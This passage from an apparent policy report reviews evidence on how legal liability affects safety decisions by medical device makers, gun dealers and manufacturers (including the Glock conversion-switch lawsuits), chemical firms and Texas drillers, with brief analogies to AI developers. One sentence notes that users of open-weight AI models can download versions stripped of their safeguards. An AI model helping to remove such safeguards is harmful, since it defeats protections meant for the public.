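The first large study of liability and innovation pointed in the opposite direction from the implant study. Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large American firms in the 1980s and found that those with higher liability insurance costs also tended to spend more on research relative to their size. They argued that liability makes new products more expensive to sell but also makes safer products more valuable, and that on average the second effect was stronger. But the correlation may also arise because firms that invent a lot pay more for insurance, since insurers can't judge the risks of new products.

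A better test comes from state laws that limited doctors' liability for malpractice. Galasso and Luo, in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that medical device patenting fell after states passed such laws. The fall was about 14 percent (Crotti 2016, *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?*) and was largest in fields where patients sue most often, such as surgery. A doctor who fears lawsuits will pay more for a device that makes mistakes less likely, so limiting doctors' liability weakens inventors' incentive to develop one.

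This is close to what Hay and Spier predict for users who can pay for the harm they cause, since doctors usually have insurance. Publicity can have a similar effect. In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), Galasso and Luo found that CT scanner manufacturers invented more, particularly features that reduce the radiation dose, after news reports that scanners had given patients too much radiation.

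Galasso and Luo's most recent study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), covers lawsuits against device makers themselves. It follows 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020, 16 of which faced mass litigation, with 215,483 individual cases in total. During the lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average, defendants were about 40 percent less likely to apply to introduce a new device of the same kind. Applications by rivals selling similar devices fell by less. Applications for other kinds of device were unaffected, patenting did not slow, and new products returned soon after the lawsuits ended.

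One reason for the pause is that a redesign may look like an admission that the old product was defective. Courts in some states let plaintiffs use such changes as evidence, and lawyers advise firms to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit. Liability can therefore delay the improvements it is meant to encourage. Firms may also wait to learn what level of safety the courts and the FDA will demand.

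Devices released during and after the lawsuits were safer, in that reports of problems with them were less likely to involve deaths or injuries. The defendants also filed more safety patents. This is some of the best evidence that liability can lead to safer design. Still, lawyers tend to sue over unusually bad devices, so the next ones would probably have been better on average anyway. The extra safety patents are harder to explain this way.

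The study also shows that litigation depends on whether victims can find out about a danger. For 20 years the FDA kept some reports of device problems in a database that the public couldn't search, and Galasso and Luo found that the likelihood of litigation depended significantly on whether such reports were public. AI companies are probably also less likely to be sued over incidents that nobody outside the company records.

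### Reconciling the studies

These studies measure different outcomes. A firm can keep filing patents during a lawsuit while holding back the products based on them, and research spending can rise while injuries stay the same. The main results are easier to reconcile if one considers whether liability fell on someone who could reduce the danger.

| Change in liability | What the people or firms concerned could do about the danger | Main result |
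|---|---|---|
| Patients sue polymer suppliers | Suppliers had little say in the design of implants | Suppliers withdrew, and implant patenting lagged |
| A state moves liability from doctors to drug companies | Doctors could prescribe less, but now had less reason to | Doctors prescribed more |
| Manufacturers' liability for old planes ends | Owners could fly more carefully, but manufacturers couldn't redesign old planes | Fewer accidents |
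| States limit doctors' liability | Doctors could buy safer devices, but now had less reason to | Fewer device patents |
| Patients sue device makers | Device makers could redesign their products | Fewer new devices during the lawsuits, safer ones afterwards |

The amount of business at stake also matters. DuPont could give up implants with almost no loss of revenue, but a company that makes only medical devices can't easily abandon its main market, so it has to find a way to sell a safer product. For firms in between, a risky group of customers is worth keeping only if precautions are cheap and effective.

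This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly. The studies cover different products, periods and laws, and none compares two suppliers that faced the same lawsuits but differed in how much control they had over their customers. RAND's *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation*, a review of the evidence on drugs, found no proof that liability's claimed harms or benefits are widespread. Nearly all the people injured in these cases were patients, pilots or passengers, and none of the studies deals with customers who use a product to harm others on purpose.

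The explanation implies that liability may affect an AI developer's decisions differently from one customer to the next. Suppose a developer earns $20,000 a year from a start-up that sells a drug-dosing assistant, and expects $30,000 a year in resulting legal costs whatever precautions it takes. It will cut the start-up off, as DuPont did with makers of permanent implants. If instead the developer could lower the expected legal costs to $10,000 by spending $5,000 a year on monitoring the assistant, it will do so and keep the customer. But monitoring lowers legal costs only if courts quickly dismiss claims against careful developers, or if it prevents enough injuries to reduce the number of lawsuits.

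## Firearms: lawsuits against dealers and manufacturers

People who shoot others seldom have the money to pay damages, so victims and cities have tried for decades to sue the companies that supplied the guns. The evidence that this pressure makes companies more careful is strongest for gun dealers, who meet their customers and can refuse a suspicious sale. After Chicago police caught dealers making illegal sales and the city sued them, the supply of new guns to the city's criminals fell by almost half, although the lawsuit was only part of the pressure on them. Manufacturers are further from the crime, and Congress has shielded them from most such lawsuits since 2005. Even so, Glock began replacing most of its pistols with redesigned ones in 2025, while six cities and states were suing it.

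### From the factory to the shooter

A new gun in the United States usually passes from its manufacturer to a distributor, then to a dealer and then to a buyer. The dealer needs a federal licence and must run a background check on the buyer. Somebody who would fail the check can ask a friend to buy the gun and hand it over, a crime known as a straw purchase. CoastTV, a Delaware broadcaster, reports that a bystander named Keshall Anderson died in a 2016 shooting in Wilmington that involved two teenagers. A straw purchaser had bought the gun involved from Cabela's, a chain of outdoor-goods stores.

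Dealers and manufacturers can reduce the danger in different ways. A dealer's clerk may notice that one customer chooses the pistol while another fills in the form. The manufacturer can't see that, but it could stop supplying dealers whose guns keep turning up at crime scenes. Only the manufacturer can change the gun's design.

A dealer loses little by refusing a suspicious sale. Suppose he makes $50 on a pistol, and one in every hundred suspicious sales leads to a lawsuit that costs him $50,000. The expected loss on each suspicious sale is then $500, ten times his profit, so he should refuse it. If nobody can sue him, he will make the sale for the $50 unless he fears an inspection, and inspections are a weak threat. According to *Firearm availability and police shootings of citizens*, the federal firearms agency (ATF) audits only an estimated 12 to 40 percent of dealers in any five-year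 period. Most dealers it finds breaking the law keep their licences.

Better screening by dealers wouldn't stop every criminal from getting a gun. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*, which covers 2010 to 2021, found that 6 to 8 percent of recovered crime guns had been reported stolen and that homemade guns became more common. But it also found that police recovered more and more guns soon after a legal purchase. These are the guns that a careful dealer has the best chance of keeping from criminals.

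### The 2005 Act and its exceptions

Around 2000, Chicago, New Orleans, Gary and other cities sued gun manufacturers, accusing them of policies that let guns reach criminals. Nearly all 23 of these lawsuits failed, according to ProPublica. The Illinois Supreme Court dismissed Chicago's lawsuit in 2004 because it thought regulating the gun industry was a job for the state legislature.

The next year, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most civil lawsuits against licensed manufacturers and sellers over harm that other people do by misusing guns. If a shooting victim argues only that the manufacturer should have supervised its dealers better, the Act will normally bar the lawsuit.

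The Act has six exceptions. Victims can still sue a seller who handed a gun to someone he should have known was likely to misuse it, or who has been convicted of knowingly supplying a gun for a crime. The Act also allows claims for breach of contract and enforcement actions by the US attorney general. Another exception, for defective guns, seldom helps people shot by criminals, because the Act treats a deliberate criminal shooting as the only cause of the injury.

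Most recent cases rely on the sixth, known as the predicate exception. To use it, the victim must show that the company knowingly broke a state or federal law on the sale or marketing of guns, and that the violation was a proximate cause of the harm (a cause close enough to count in law).

Mexico tried to use this exception against Smith & Wesson and other American companies. It alleged that they had violated federal law by aiding illegal sales to the traffickers who arm its drug cartels. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The Court held that even if the manufacturers knew some dealers were selling to traffickers, failing to stop those dealers did not amount to helping them. Mexico had not identified particular lawbreaking dealers whom the manufacturers were deliberately assisting, and the manufacturers sold mostly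 to distributors, not to dealers.

The decision protects a manufacturer that does nothing about its dealers, unless another law requires it to act. New York passed the first such law, and New Jersey, California, Illinois, Delaware and Maryland have their own versions. New Jersey's public nuisance law, for example, requires gun companies to have reasonable controls over how they make, sell and market their products. A company that knowingly fails to do so has arguably broken a state law on the sale of guns, which would allow plaintiffs to sue under the predicate exception.

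New Jersey's law makes a company liable for merely unreasonable conduct and treats that conduct as a proximate cause of the harm even if a criminal acted in between. Glock objected that allowing suits under such a law would defeat the purpose of the federal Act. In the Superior Court of New Jersey's *Order Denying Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Lisa Adubato let the case go ahead. She thought the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in Mexico's lawsuit helped the state, because it confirmed that a manufacturer can be liable for a third party's crime if its own violation contributed to it. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so her ruling doesn't establish that Glock did anything wrong.

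If other courts agree, the state laws restore something close to ordinary negligence liability for gun manufacturers, but only in some states. By 2024, 32 states had instead given the industry extra protection in their own courts. Indiana passed a law that year to end the city of Gary's lawsuit, the last remaining suit from the original wave.

It is hard to tell whether the 2005 Act made manufacturers less careful. That would require a record of their precautions before and after it passed, such as how often they cut off dealers or which models had built-in locks. Counts of crime guns are a poor substitute, since they also depend on dealers, buyers and the police. The Act may not have changed the threat of damages much at first, because courts were already dismissing the cities' lawsuits. Its larger effect may have been to discourage lawyers from looking for better arguments. *Challenging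 Gun Industry Immunity* (2026), a keynote speech in the William & Mary Law Review, remarks that people had assumed since 2005 that such cases were impossible.

### What dealers did under pressure

In *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers* (2006), Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues studied Chicago, Detroit and Gary, where police had caught dealers making illegal sales to undercover officers and the cities had then sued. They counted the guns that police recovered from crimes within a year of their first retail sale. When a gun reaches a criminal that fast, the buyer may well have bought it for him. They compared recoveries before and after the stings and checked the results against other cities.

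In Chicago, the flow of new guns to criminals, measured by the new crime guns police recovered, dropped abruptly by 46.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval 30.5 to 58.6 percent). Detroit had a gradual decline. Gary had no significant change, but it is much smaller than the other two cities, which would have made a real effect harder to detect. The comparison cities showed no change when the stings happened in Chicago and Detroit, so a national trend is unlikely to explain the declines.

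The decline can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone, because the stings also exposed dealers to criminal charges, the loss of their licences and bad publicity. The stings may also have deterred straw buyers, in which case some of the decline came from fewer attempted purchases rather than from dealers refusing sales. The abrupt drop in Chicago can't have been a response to actual damages, because it came years before the Illinois Supreme Court dismissed the city's case, but dealers may still have feared that they would have to pay.

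Badger Guns & Ammo, a dealer near Milwaukee, changed its sales practices without being sued. In 1999, after federal data showed that more crime guns came from the store than from any other dealer in the country, it stopped selling the small, cheap handguns known as Saturday night specials, but it did not screen customers more carefully. Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli (2006), in *Effects of a Gun Dealer's Change in Sales Practices on the Supply of Guns to Criminals*, found that the flow of new guns to Milwaukee's criminals then fell by about 44 percent. The owner may also have worried about lawsuits, since cities were suing dealers elsewhere that year, but embarrassment was the immediate pressure.

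In 2003 Congress restricted the release of data that trace crime guns to dealers and gave dealers other protections from scrutiny. Webster and three colleagues studied the Milwaukee store again in *Temporal Association Between Federal Gun Laws and the Diversion of Guns* (2012) and found that the number of guns that went from the store to criminals within a year of sale roughly tripled after the new protections. They also found that while the store wasn't selling cheap handguns, the number of new crime guns from other dealers rose by about 43 percent, a sign that criminals had switched suppliers. This is the usual weakness of withdrawing a product as a safety measure, but the increase did not cancel out the benefit because other dealers had been selling fewer of these guns to begin with.

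New York City's lawsuits are better evidence that litigation itself can change dealers' behaviour. In 2006 the city sent private investigators with hidden cameras to gun shops in five other states. The investigators acted out an obvious straw purchase, with one person choosing the gun and another filling in the form. The city sued 27 dealers, and most of them settled. The settlements typically required a dealer to accept a court-appointed monitor, who watched its sales and checked its records. *Spurring Responsible Firearms Sales Practices through Litigation* (Webster and Vernick, 2013) studied ten of the dealers and found that guns from these dealers became about 84 percent less likely to turn up in a New York crime.

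| Dealers | City sued | Undercover purchases | Other pressure | Change in new crime guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around Chicago | Yes | Yes | Publicity, possible prosecution | Down 46.4%, abruptly |
| Around Detroit | Yes | Yes | Publicity, possible prosecution | Down, gradually |
| Around Gary | Yes | Yes | Publicity, possible prosecution | No significant change |
| Milwaukee store, 1999 | No | No | Publicity | Down about 44% across the city |
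| Milwaukee store, after 2003 | No | No | Less scrutiny than before | Roughly tripled for the store |
| Ten dealers sued by New York | Yes | Yes | Court-appointed monitor | Down about 84% in New York |

These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that New York's approach was about twice as effective as Chicago's. New York chose dealers that had supplied unusually many of its crime guns, and some of them would probably have supplied fewer in later years anyway. Traffickers may also have moved to shops that the city hadn't sued. Still, an 84 percent drop is large. New York's lawsuit also led directly to a precaution, because the settlements let the monitor check what the dealers did, whereas dealers who only paid damages could have carried on as before.

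None of the studies shows that fewer people were shot. Criminals who can't get new guns may use old ones, and data on guns recovered by police don't show how many did.

Lawsuits against dealers have continued under the exceptions to the 2005 Act. Minnesota sued the retailer Fleet Farm in 2022 for negligently selling guns to straw purchasers. A federal court has upheld the whole case, according to *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against Glock* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2025). In 2021, Chicago sued Westforth Sports, a small shop in Gary, after police had traced hundreds of recovered guns to it. A judge dismissed the case in 2023 for lack of jurisdiction, but the shop has since closed. Its owner said he had followed the law and worked hard to prevent illegal sales. If the lawsuit contributed to the closure, it must have been because of the cost of fighting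 it. Legal costs also led DuPont to stop supplying implant makers.

### Smith & Wesson's agreement and Remington's settlement

In March 2000 Smith & Wesson became the only major manufacturer to promise wide-ranging changes in return for relief from the cities' lawsuits. It agreed with the Clinton administration and several cities to put locks on its guns, work on a pistol that only its owner could fire, and add a hidden serial number that criminals would find harder to remove. It also agreed to sell only through dealers who followed a code of conduct, which required background checks on every sale at gun shows and limited bulk purchases. The agreement covered both safer design and the screening of customers. If the company had carried it out in full, it would have been a strong example of liability making a manufacturer invest in safety.

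Gun owners responded with a boycott, which the National Rifle Association (NRA) encouraged, and sales fell sharply. The company's British owner, Tomkins, had bought it for $112 million in 1987 and sold it in 2001 to a buyer that paid $15 million and took on its debts. The low price reflected the pending lawsuits as well as the boycott. The new owner did not carry out most of the agreement and the Bush administration did not enforce it, although internal locks did become common on the company's revolvers. Other manufacturers could see that the one company that had settled was in worse trouble than those that had kept fighting.

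The Smith & Wesson boycott is a problem for the theory that customers reward safety. In Hay and Spier's model, buyers who will have to pay for any harm look for the safer product. Smith & Wesson's customers mostly didn't expect to harm anyone, and they saw the agreement as a surrender to people who wanted to restrict gun ownership. A boycott works because buyers can go to a competitor. If a court or a law had imposed the same terms on every manufacturer, buyers couldn't have avoided them by switching.

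The case against Remington went further in court but had less effect on its guns. In 2012, a gunman used one of its Bushmaster rifles to kill 20 children and six educators at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The families argued that Remington had broken a state law against unethical marketing with advertisements that appealed to troubled young men, including one with the slogan "Consider your man card reissued." The state's highest court agreed that the claim fitted the predicate exception, and the families settled for $73 million in 2022.

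By then Remington had gone bankrupt and sold its businesses, so its insurers paid, and the company could no longer respond by making anything safer. Other manufacturers and their insurers learned that the 2005 Act would not always protect them. But since the claim was about advertising, the cheapest way for them to avoid a similar one was to change their advertisements without changing the rifles or who bought them.

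### The lawsuits over Glock switches

Glock's ordinary pistols are semi-automatic, so each pull of the trigger fires one shot. Criminals can turn many of them into machine guns by adding a small device called a switch, which makes the pistol keep firing while the shooter holds the trigger. A switch costs less than $20, and criminals can buy one online or print one. Glock doesn't make switches, and possessing one is a federal crime. Several other wrongdoers therefore usually come between Glock and the victim: whoever made the switch, whoever installed it and whoever fired the gun.

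The plaintiffs argue that Glock's design makes the conversion unusually easy and that Glock has long known this, which Minnesota dates to at least 1988. New Jersey alleges that Glock had already shown in Europe that it could build pistols that resist switches. The problem grew quickly before the lawsuits. Police recovered 11,088 conversion devices of all kinds from 2019 to 2023, more than half of them in 2023, according to federal figures reported by Everytown (2025), a gun-control organisation whose lawyers represent several of the plaintiffs.

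Chicago was the first to sue Glock, in March 2024. That summer it dropped the case and filed a broader one in state court against Glock and two local gun shops. New Jersey and Minnesota sued Glock in December 2024, Maryland and Baltimore in February 2025, and Seattle that September. Minnesota sought a court order requiring Glock to change the design, as well as penalties and Glock's profits. Between August and October 2025, judges in Minnesota, Illinois and New Jersey refused to dismiss the cases. Glock now had to prepare for discovery, when each side can demand the other's internal documents, including any on what the company knew about switches.

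Meanwhile, Glock discontinued 34 models in April 2025, saying it wanted to focus on products that would "drive future innovation and growth", as Smoking Gun's *Facing Pressure, Glock Is Set to Phase Out Current Pistols* reports. In October 2025, California's governor signed AB 1127, which bans dealers from selling pistols that people can easily convert with a switch. About ten days later, news broke that Glock would stop making nearly all of its existing pistols by the end of November and replace them with a new line, the V Series.

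Glock said the V Series would "establish a baseline of products while simplifying our processes", in an announcement quoted in The Firearm Blog's *Say Goodbye to Glock, Say Hello to Glock V*. In December Glock presented its sixth generation of pistols, also marked with a V. *Glock Unveils Its GEN6, V-Series Pistols* (2025), in the NRA's magazine American Rifleman, reported that the new pistols had a reshaped metal plate at the back of the slide instead of the plastic one on older models, as part of an effort to make switches harder to install.

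The new pistols didn't end the lawsuits. Philadelphia sued in March 2026, and the same month a judge allowed Maryland and Baltimore's case to proceed. Delaware sued Glock and its Austrian parent on 22 October 2026 under a law named after Keshall Anderson (State of Delaware, *Delaware files landmark lawsuit against Glock*, 2026). Delaware alleges that Glock knowingly designed, marketed and sold pistols that are easy to convert.

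By August, California, Maryland, Connecticut and New York had passed bans on convertible pistols (Bishop, 2026, *Second amendment groups sue New York over ‘Glock’ handgun ban*). In September Glock itself sued over Connecticut's ban, which covers new pistols that can be "readily converted" into automatic weapons. It argued that the ban shouldn't apply to its guns and is unconstitutionally vague if it does (Law360, *Glock Says Conn. Ban On 'Convertible Pistols' Is Too Vague*). Glock said it had asked officials whether certain pistols were illegal and got no clear answer.

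In November, Glock, other manufacturers and the trade association NSSF (2026) sued over Maryland's ban, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Maryland avoids some of the vagueness by banning a specific part, the cross-shaped "cruciform" trigger bar that Glock pioneered and other companies copied. But the ban covers every pistol with that part, however hard the pistol is to convert. A manufacturer that has made conversion harder without replacing the part gains nothing under such a ban, although it could cite the improvement when defending a negligence claim.

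### Why Glock changed the design

The redesign could have been a response to the lawsuits, to the sales bans, or part of an update Glock had planned anyway. Glock hasn't published the internal documents that would show which, and most of the commentary comes from people with a stake in the answer.

Some of Glock's supporters prefer the third explanation. The Glock Collectors Association's *The GLOCK V Series is Coming* offers the opinion that the company had had a plan for years. American Rifleman adds that the range was overdue for an update and that Glock was examining the problem of switches two years before the first official complaint. An update explains the new grip, the flat trigger and the larger guard for the shooter's hand, but not why Glock worked on resistance to switches, a feature that law-abiding customers have no reason to pay for. The threat of damages is supposed to work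 before anybody sues, so even if Glock began that work around 2022, it may have done so because it expected lawsuits.

California's ban put more immediate pressure on manufacturers. A manufacturer can fight a lawsuit for years and may win, but the ban cuts off its sales on a fixed date, 1 July 2026. Shadow Systems, which makes similar pistols, says the ban cost it 11 percent of its business, or nearly $3.8 million a year, according to The Baltimore Focal's *Third Lawsuit Challenges Maryland's Ban on 'Machine Gun Convertible' Pistols* (2026). City of Seattle (2025) puts Glock's handgun revenue at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If Glock lost the same proportion, it would lose $11 million a year for every $100 million of revenue, though California may account for a different share of its sales.

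News of the V Series came ten days after the governor signed the ban, but this timing is weak evidence that the ban prompted the redesign, because Glock could not have redesigned a range of pistols in ten days. Glock could have been preparing for the ban since a legislator introduced the bill in February 2025, but by then Chicago had been suing the company for almost a year.

The new pistols also don't meet California's requirements, American Rifleman reports. The state offered manufacturers an easier route to approval for an existing pistol if they changed only the features that made it convertible, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The sixth-generation Glocks seem unlikely to qualify because they also have new grips and triggers. If Glock's main aim had been to save its California sales, it would presumably have designed the pistols to meet the state's rules.

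American Rifleman, though hostile to the lawsuits, gives the best evidence that they mattered. It says the plaintiffs had accused Glock of not even trying to fix the problem, and that by making conversion harder the company "took away a major element" of their case. Negligence law should affect a manufacturer this way, because taking a cheap precaution weakens the plaintiffs' claim. This also fits with Glock accepting a partial improvement, since a company can defend itself against a claim of carelessness with a reasonable design, even if people can still get around it.

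Glock was probably going to update its pistols anyway, but the lawsuits and proposed bans probably led it to include switch resistance in the new design, or to do so sooner. How much each contributed may never be clear, because they were parts of one campaign. Everytown's lawyers represented Chicago while its political arm sponsored California's bill. Besides the ban, the bill gave plaintiffs a further ground for suing. It widened gun companies' duty to have "reasonable controls" to include measures against switches, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1127* (2025) explains.

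### How much safer the new pistols are

Everytown welcomed the V Series but said testing would have to show whether it resists conversion. American Rifleman calls the new pistols more difficult, "though not impossible", to convert. A post on a gun-owners' site, *Glock's New V-Series Just Hit a Major Problem*, reports that illegal conversion devices for them are already in circulation, but that the user must also modify the gun. These accounts come from campaigners and the gun press, not from a laboratory or the police, so they are weak evidence of how well the design works.

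If the reports are accurate, the redesign has made conversion more work without preventing it, which could still reduce the number of conversions. According to Everytown, converting an older Glock takes a few minutes and a screwdriver. About half of the people police arrested in Baltimore in connection with converted Glocks were under 21, according to the complaint summarised in Everytown Law's *Baltimore and Maryland Sue Glock for Harming Marylanders’ Public Health and Safety*. Some of them would presumably be unable or unwilling to alter the gun itself. Others would find somebody to do it for them, just as users of an open-weight AI model can download a version that someone else has stripped of its safeguards.

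Police records could eventually give a better answer. If the new design works, V pistols should make up a much smaller share of the converted guns police recover than of recent Glock sales. The total number of converted guns alone would be misleading, because criminals can go on converting the older pistols already in circulation for decades.

The redesign doesn't end Glock's liability, because the plaintiffs want compensation for the older pistols it has already sold. It may even help the plaintiffs. Everytown said the redesign confirmed that "it's always been within Glock's power to address this deadly problem". Fear of such arguments is one reason medical device makers hold back new models during lawsuits. Glock went ahead anyway, perhaps because each additional year of selling the old design would have added to the claims against it.

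Glock's defenders say that its critics will never be satisfied, and NRA-ILA's *Philadelphia Joins in on Deceptive Lawsuits Against Glock* (2026) objects to continuing "legal warfare". If a manufacturer expects the same lawsuits whether or not it improves its product, the lawsuits give it no reason to improve. Glock still has some reason, because a pistol that resists conversion should at least lead to fewer claims over future shootings. Other manufacturers are more likely to follow its example if judges and juries treat the V Series more leniently than the pistols it replaced.

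## Chemicals: pollution liability and suppliers of dangerous inputs

Chemical companies can harm people directly, when their waste leaks, or indirectly, when a customer spills a chemical they sold or makes a bomb from it. Economists have mostly studied direct pollution. They find that companies pollute less when they expect to pay for the damage, but that some avoid paying by leaving dangerous work to firms with few assets. When a customer does the harm, American courts have usually protected the supplier. Governments can also shut a supplier down. When US officials did this to two suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients in 1995, hospital admissions linked to the drug fell by half, but most of the effect was gone within 18 months.

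### State clean-up laws and toxic spills

The federal Superfund law of 1980 makes companies pay to clean up badly contaminated sites, even if they were not careless. Most states later passed their own versions for less serious sites. Some imposed strict liability, while others required the state to prove negligence. The number of states with strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995, which let economists compare the two rules.

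Alberini and Austin (1998), in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, counted the spills that companies and others reported to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). After adjusting for the number of factories and mines, they found that states with strict liability generally had 30 to 70 percent more spills than states with negligence rules.

Strict liability may not have caused the extra spills, since states with many spills have more reason to pass strict laws. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (1999), Alberini and Austin tried to correct for this. They counted the people injured in spills and compared the states in several ways.

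| What the comparison allows for | Injuries under strict liability, compared with negligence |
|---|---|
| Industry, population and similar factors | More than twice as many |
| Lasting differences between states | About 40% more |
| The tendency of states with serious spills to adopt strict liability | About half as many |

The last comparison supports liability, but it depends on a doubtful assumption. Alberini and Austin predicted which states would adopt strict liability, partly from their past spills, and used that prediction in place of the actual law. This works only if past spills are linked to current injuries only through the law, but a state with bad spills in its past probably still has dangerous factories. In a separate check, they found that injuries fell by about 10 percent in the five years after a state adopted strict liability, but that estimate doesn't separate the law's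 effect from any nationwide decline.

Even a perfect comparison would have measured only what the state laws added, because Superfund already imposed strict liability at the worst sites in every state. The two papers are therefore weak evidence about how much liability reduces spills. They are more useful as evidence about small firms. In states with strict liability, the number of acid, ammonia and chlorine spills rose with the number of factories that had fewer than 20 workers, but not with the number of larger ones. Shavell's theory of judgment-proof injurers predicts roughly this pattern. It may also reflect larger firms handing their most dangerous work to smaller ones.

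### Handing dangerous work to small firms

In 1973 Allied Chemical handed the dangerous work of making the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Allied sold Life Sciences the raw materials and bought back the finished pesticide. Alberini and Austin recount that Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant and that its fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. Both companies illegally discharged Kepone into the James River. The EPA fined Life Sciences $3.8 million but never collected it, because by then the company was worth $32.

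Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the same behaviour across the American economy. They studied dangers such as carcinogens, which can make workers ill decades after exposure. A firm has a strong incentive to avoid liability because the damages may be enormous, and it has many years to do so. It can transfer the dangerous step of production to a small company, which may have closed by the time anyone falls ill.

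Liability rules for these dangers changed in the early 1970s. Ringleb and Wiggins used data from 1967 to 1980 and linked the change to a substantial increase in small corporations' rate of entry into risky industries. They concluded that such transfers might be a significant problem.

Their evidence is indirect, because they observed new firms appearing but did not observe large firms giving up dangerous work. Liability can also bring in small firms that intend to pay for any harm they cause. If doubling a plant's output more than doubles its expected harm, liability costs less per unit of output at small plants than at large ones, so more firms will share the market.

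Alberini and Austin found little sign of a general shift to small firms after states adopted strict liability. Factories with fewer than 20 workers rose only from 67 to 70 percent of the total between 1987 and 1995, and their share was about the same under strict liability as under negligence. Large firms could still have moved their riskiest work to existing small factories, and these totals would not show it. The Kepone case shows that a company can use a small contractor this way, but nobody has established how common this is.

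### Parent companies after the Bestfoods decision

A large company can also keep a dangerous plant but limit its liability by putting the plant into a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. If the subsidiary goes bankrupt, the parent normally loses only what it invested. Suppose a subsidiary is worth $10 million and has a 10 percent chance of contaminating a site that will cost $43 million to clean up, the average for sites on Superfund's priority list. New equipment costing $1 million would halve the chance. If the parent is liable for the full bill, the equipment saves it $2.15 million in expected costs, so it is worth buying. If the parent can lose only the subsidiary, the equipment saves it $500,000, which is less than the equipment costs, so the parent doesn't buy it.

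Until 1998, a parent company's liability under Superfund depended on where the plant was, because federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent was liable (Hopkins 1999, *United States v. Bestfoods*). Some held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or even if it only had the power to. Others held it liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for instance by using the subsidiary for fraud.

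In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the broader tests for holding a parent company liable for a subsidiary's pollution. A parent now has to pay only if it abused the corporate form or ran the polluting plant itself. It can appoint the subsidiary's directors, approve its budget and set its general policies without becoming liable.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the decision as a natural experiment, because it reduced parents' liability in about half the country and changed little elsewhere. Their EPA data covered plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. They focused on ground pollution, such as waste in landfills, because Superfund mostly deals with contaminated land. Their main estimates compare plants that had the same parent and used the same chemicals but were in different parts of the country.

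In the five years after the decision, ground pollution rose by 5 to 9 percent at the affected plants relative to the others. The increase was about 17 percent at plants whose parent companies were listed on the stock market. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, so a regional boom or a change in local attitudes to pollution is unlikely to explain the result. The direction is more certain than the exact percentages, which depend on how one treats the roughly 85 percent of records that show no ground pollution.

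Akey and Appel found that the affected plants also became 15 to 17 percent less likely to modify their equipment or processes to prevent pollution. The plants didn't produce more or hire more workers, so the extra pollution seems to have come from spending less on safety. Cheap measures such as better record-keeping continued as before. The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances, where the parent's liability matters most, and it included chemicals known to harm people.

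This is some of the best evidence that liability affects investment in precautions, and it concerns companies one step removed from the pollution. Bellon's study of lenders, which also covers factories and hazardous waste, found a similar effect. In both cases, pollution rose after the law stopped holding a company responsible for a polluter it could influence. But a parent company has far more influence than most suppliers, since it can order a new filter for its subsidiary's plant, while a chemical manufacturer can only ask its customer to buy one.

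*Bestfoods* also gives parent companies a reason not to manage their subsidiaries' waste themselves. A parent risks becoming liable for the clean-up if it sends an engineer to take charge of the waste, but probably not if it only cuts the subsidiary's waste budget. An AI company could exploit the same distinction by putting its riskiest product into a subsidiary with little money and letting the subsidiary make the safety decisions.

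### Making Texas drillers post bonds

Governments can stop firms from using bankruptcy to escape liability by making them arrange payment in advance. Texas did this for oil and gas drillers, which are supposed to plug their wells when production ends. An unplugged well can leak methane, brine and toxic chemicals. If its owner has gone bankrupt, the well becomes an "orphan" and the state has to plug it. Many Texas drillers are tiny. Around 2000, the smallest fifth each had revenue of at most $26,600 a year, less than it can cost to plug one well.

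A 2001 law required every driller to post a bond, which is a guarantee from an insurer or bank (or a cash deposit), to cover at least some of these costs. Each driller had to comply at their first annual licence renewal from March 2002 onward. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compared drillers whose renewals fell shortly before and shortly after the rule began. The state assigned the renewal months, so drillers couldn't delay the requirement by choosing a later month.

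About 10 percent of drillers left the industry at renewal just before the change, and about 16 percent just after it. Boomhower also estimated how exit rates varied with driller size.

| Size of driller | Left in the year before the bond rule | Left in the year it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
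| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Departing drillers abandoned fewer wells once the bond rule applied to them. The number they orphaned fell from about 16 a month to about three, and from 0.08 to 0.025 per lease (an area that a firm has the right to drill). Violations of state environmental rules also fell by about 23 percent. Violations of water protection rules declined among small drillers but not large ones, partly because the small firms with the worst records had closed, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

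Withdrawal worked well here because it mainly removed the riskier firms. Insurers price a driller's bond according to its finances and safety record, so a careless driller pays more. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. By contrast, the suppliers that stopped supplying medical implant makers cut off good and bad customers alike, and in Hay and Spier's counterexample it was the harmless buyers who left. Bonds can still drive out a careful small firm, because even a safe firm must pay the insurer's fees or tie up its own cash.

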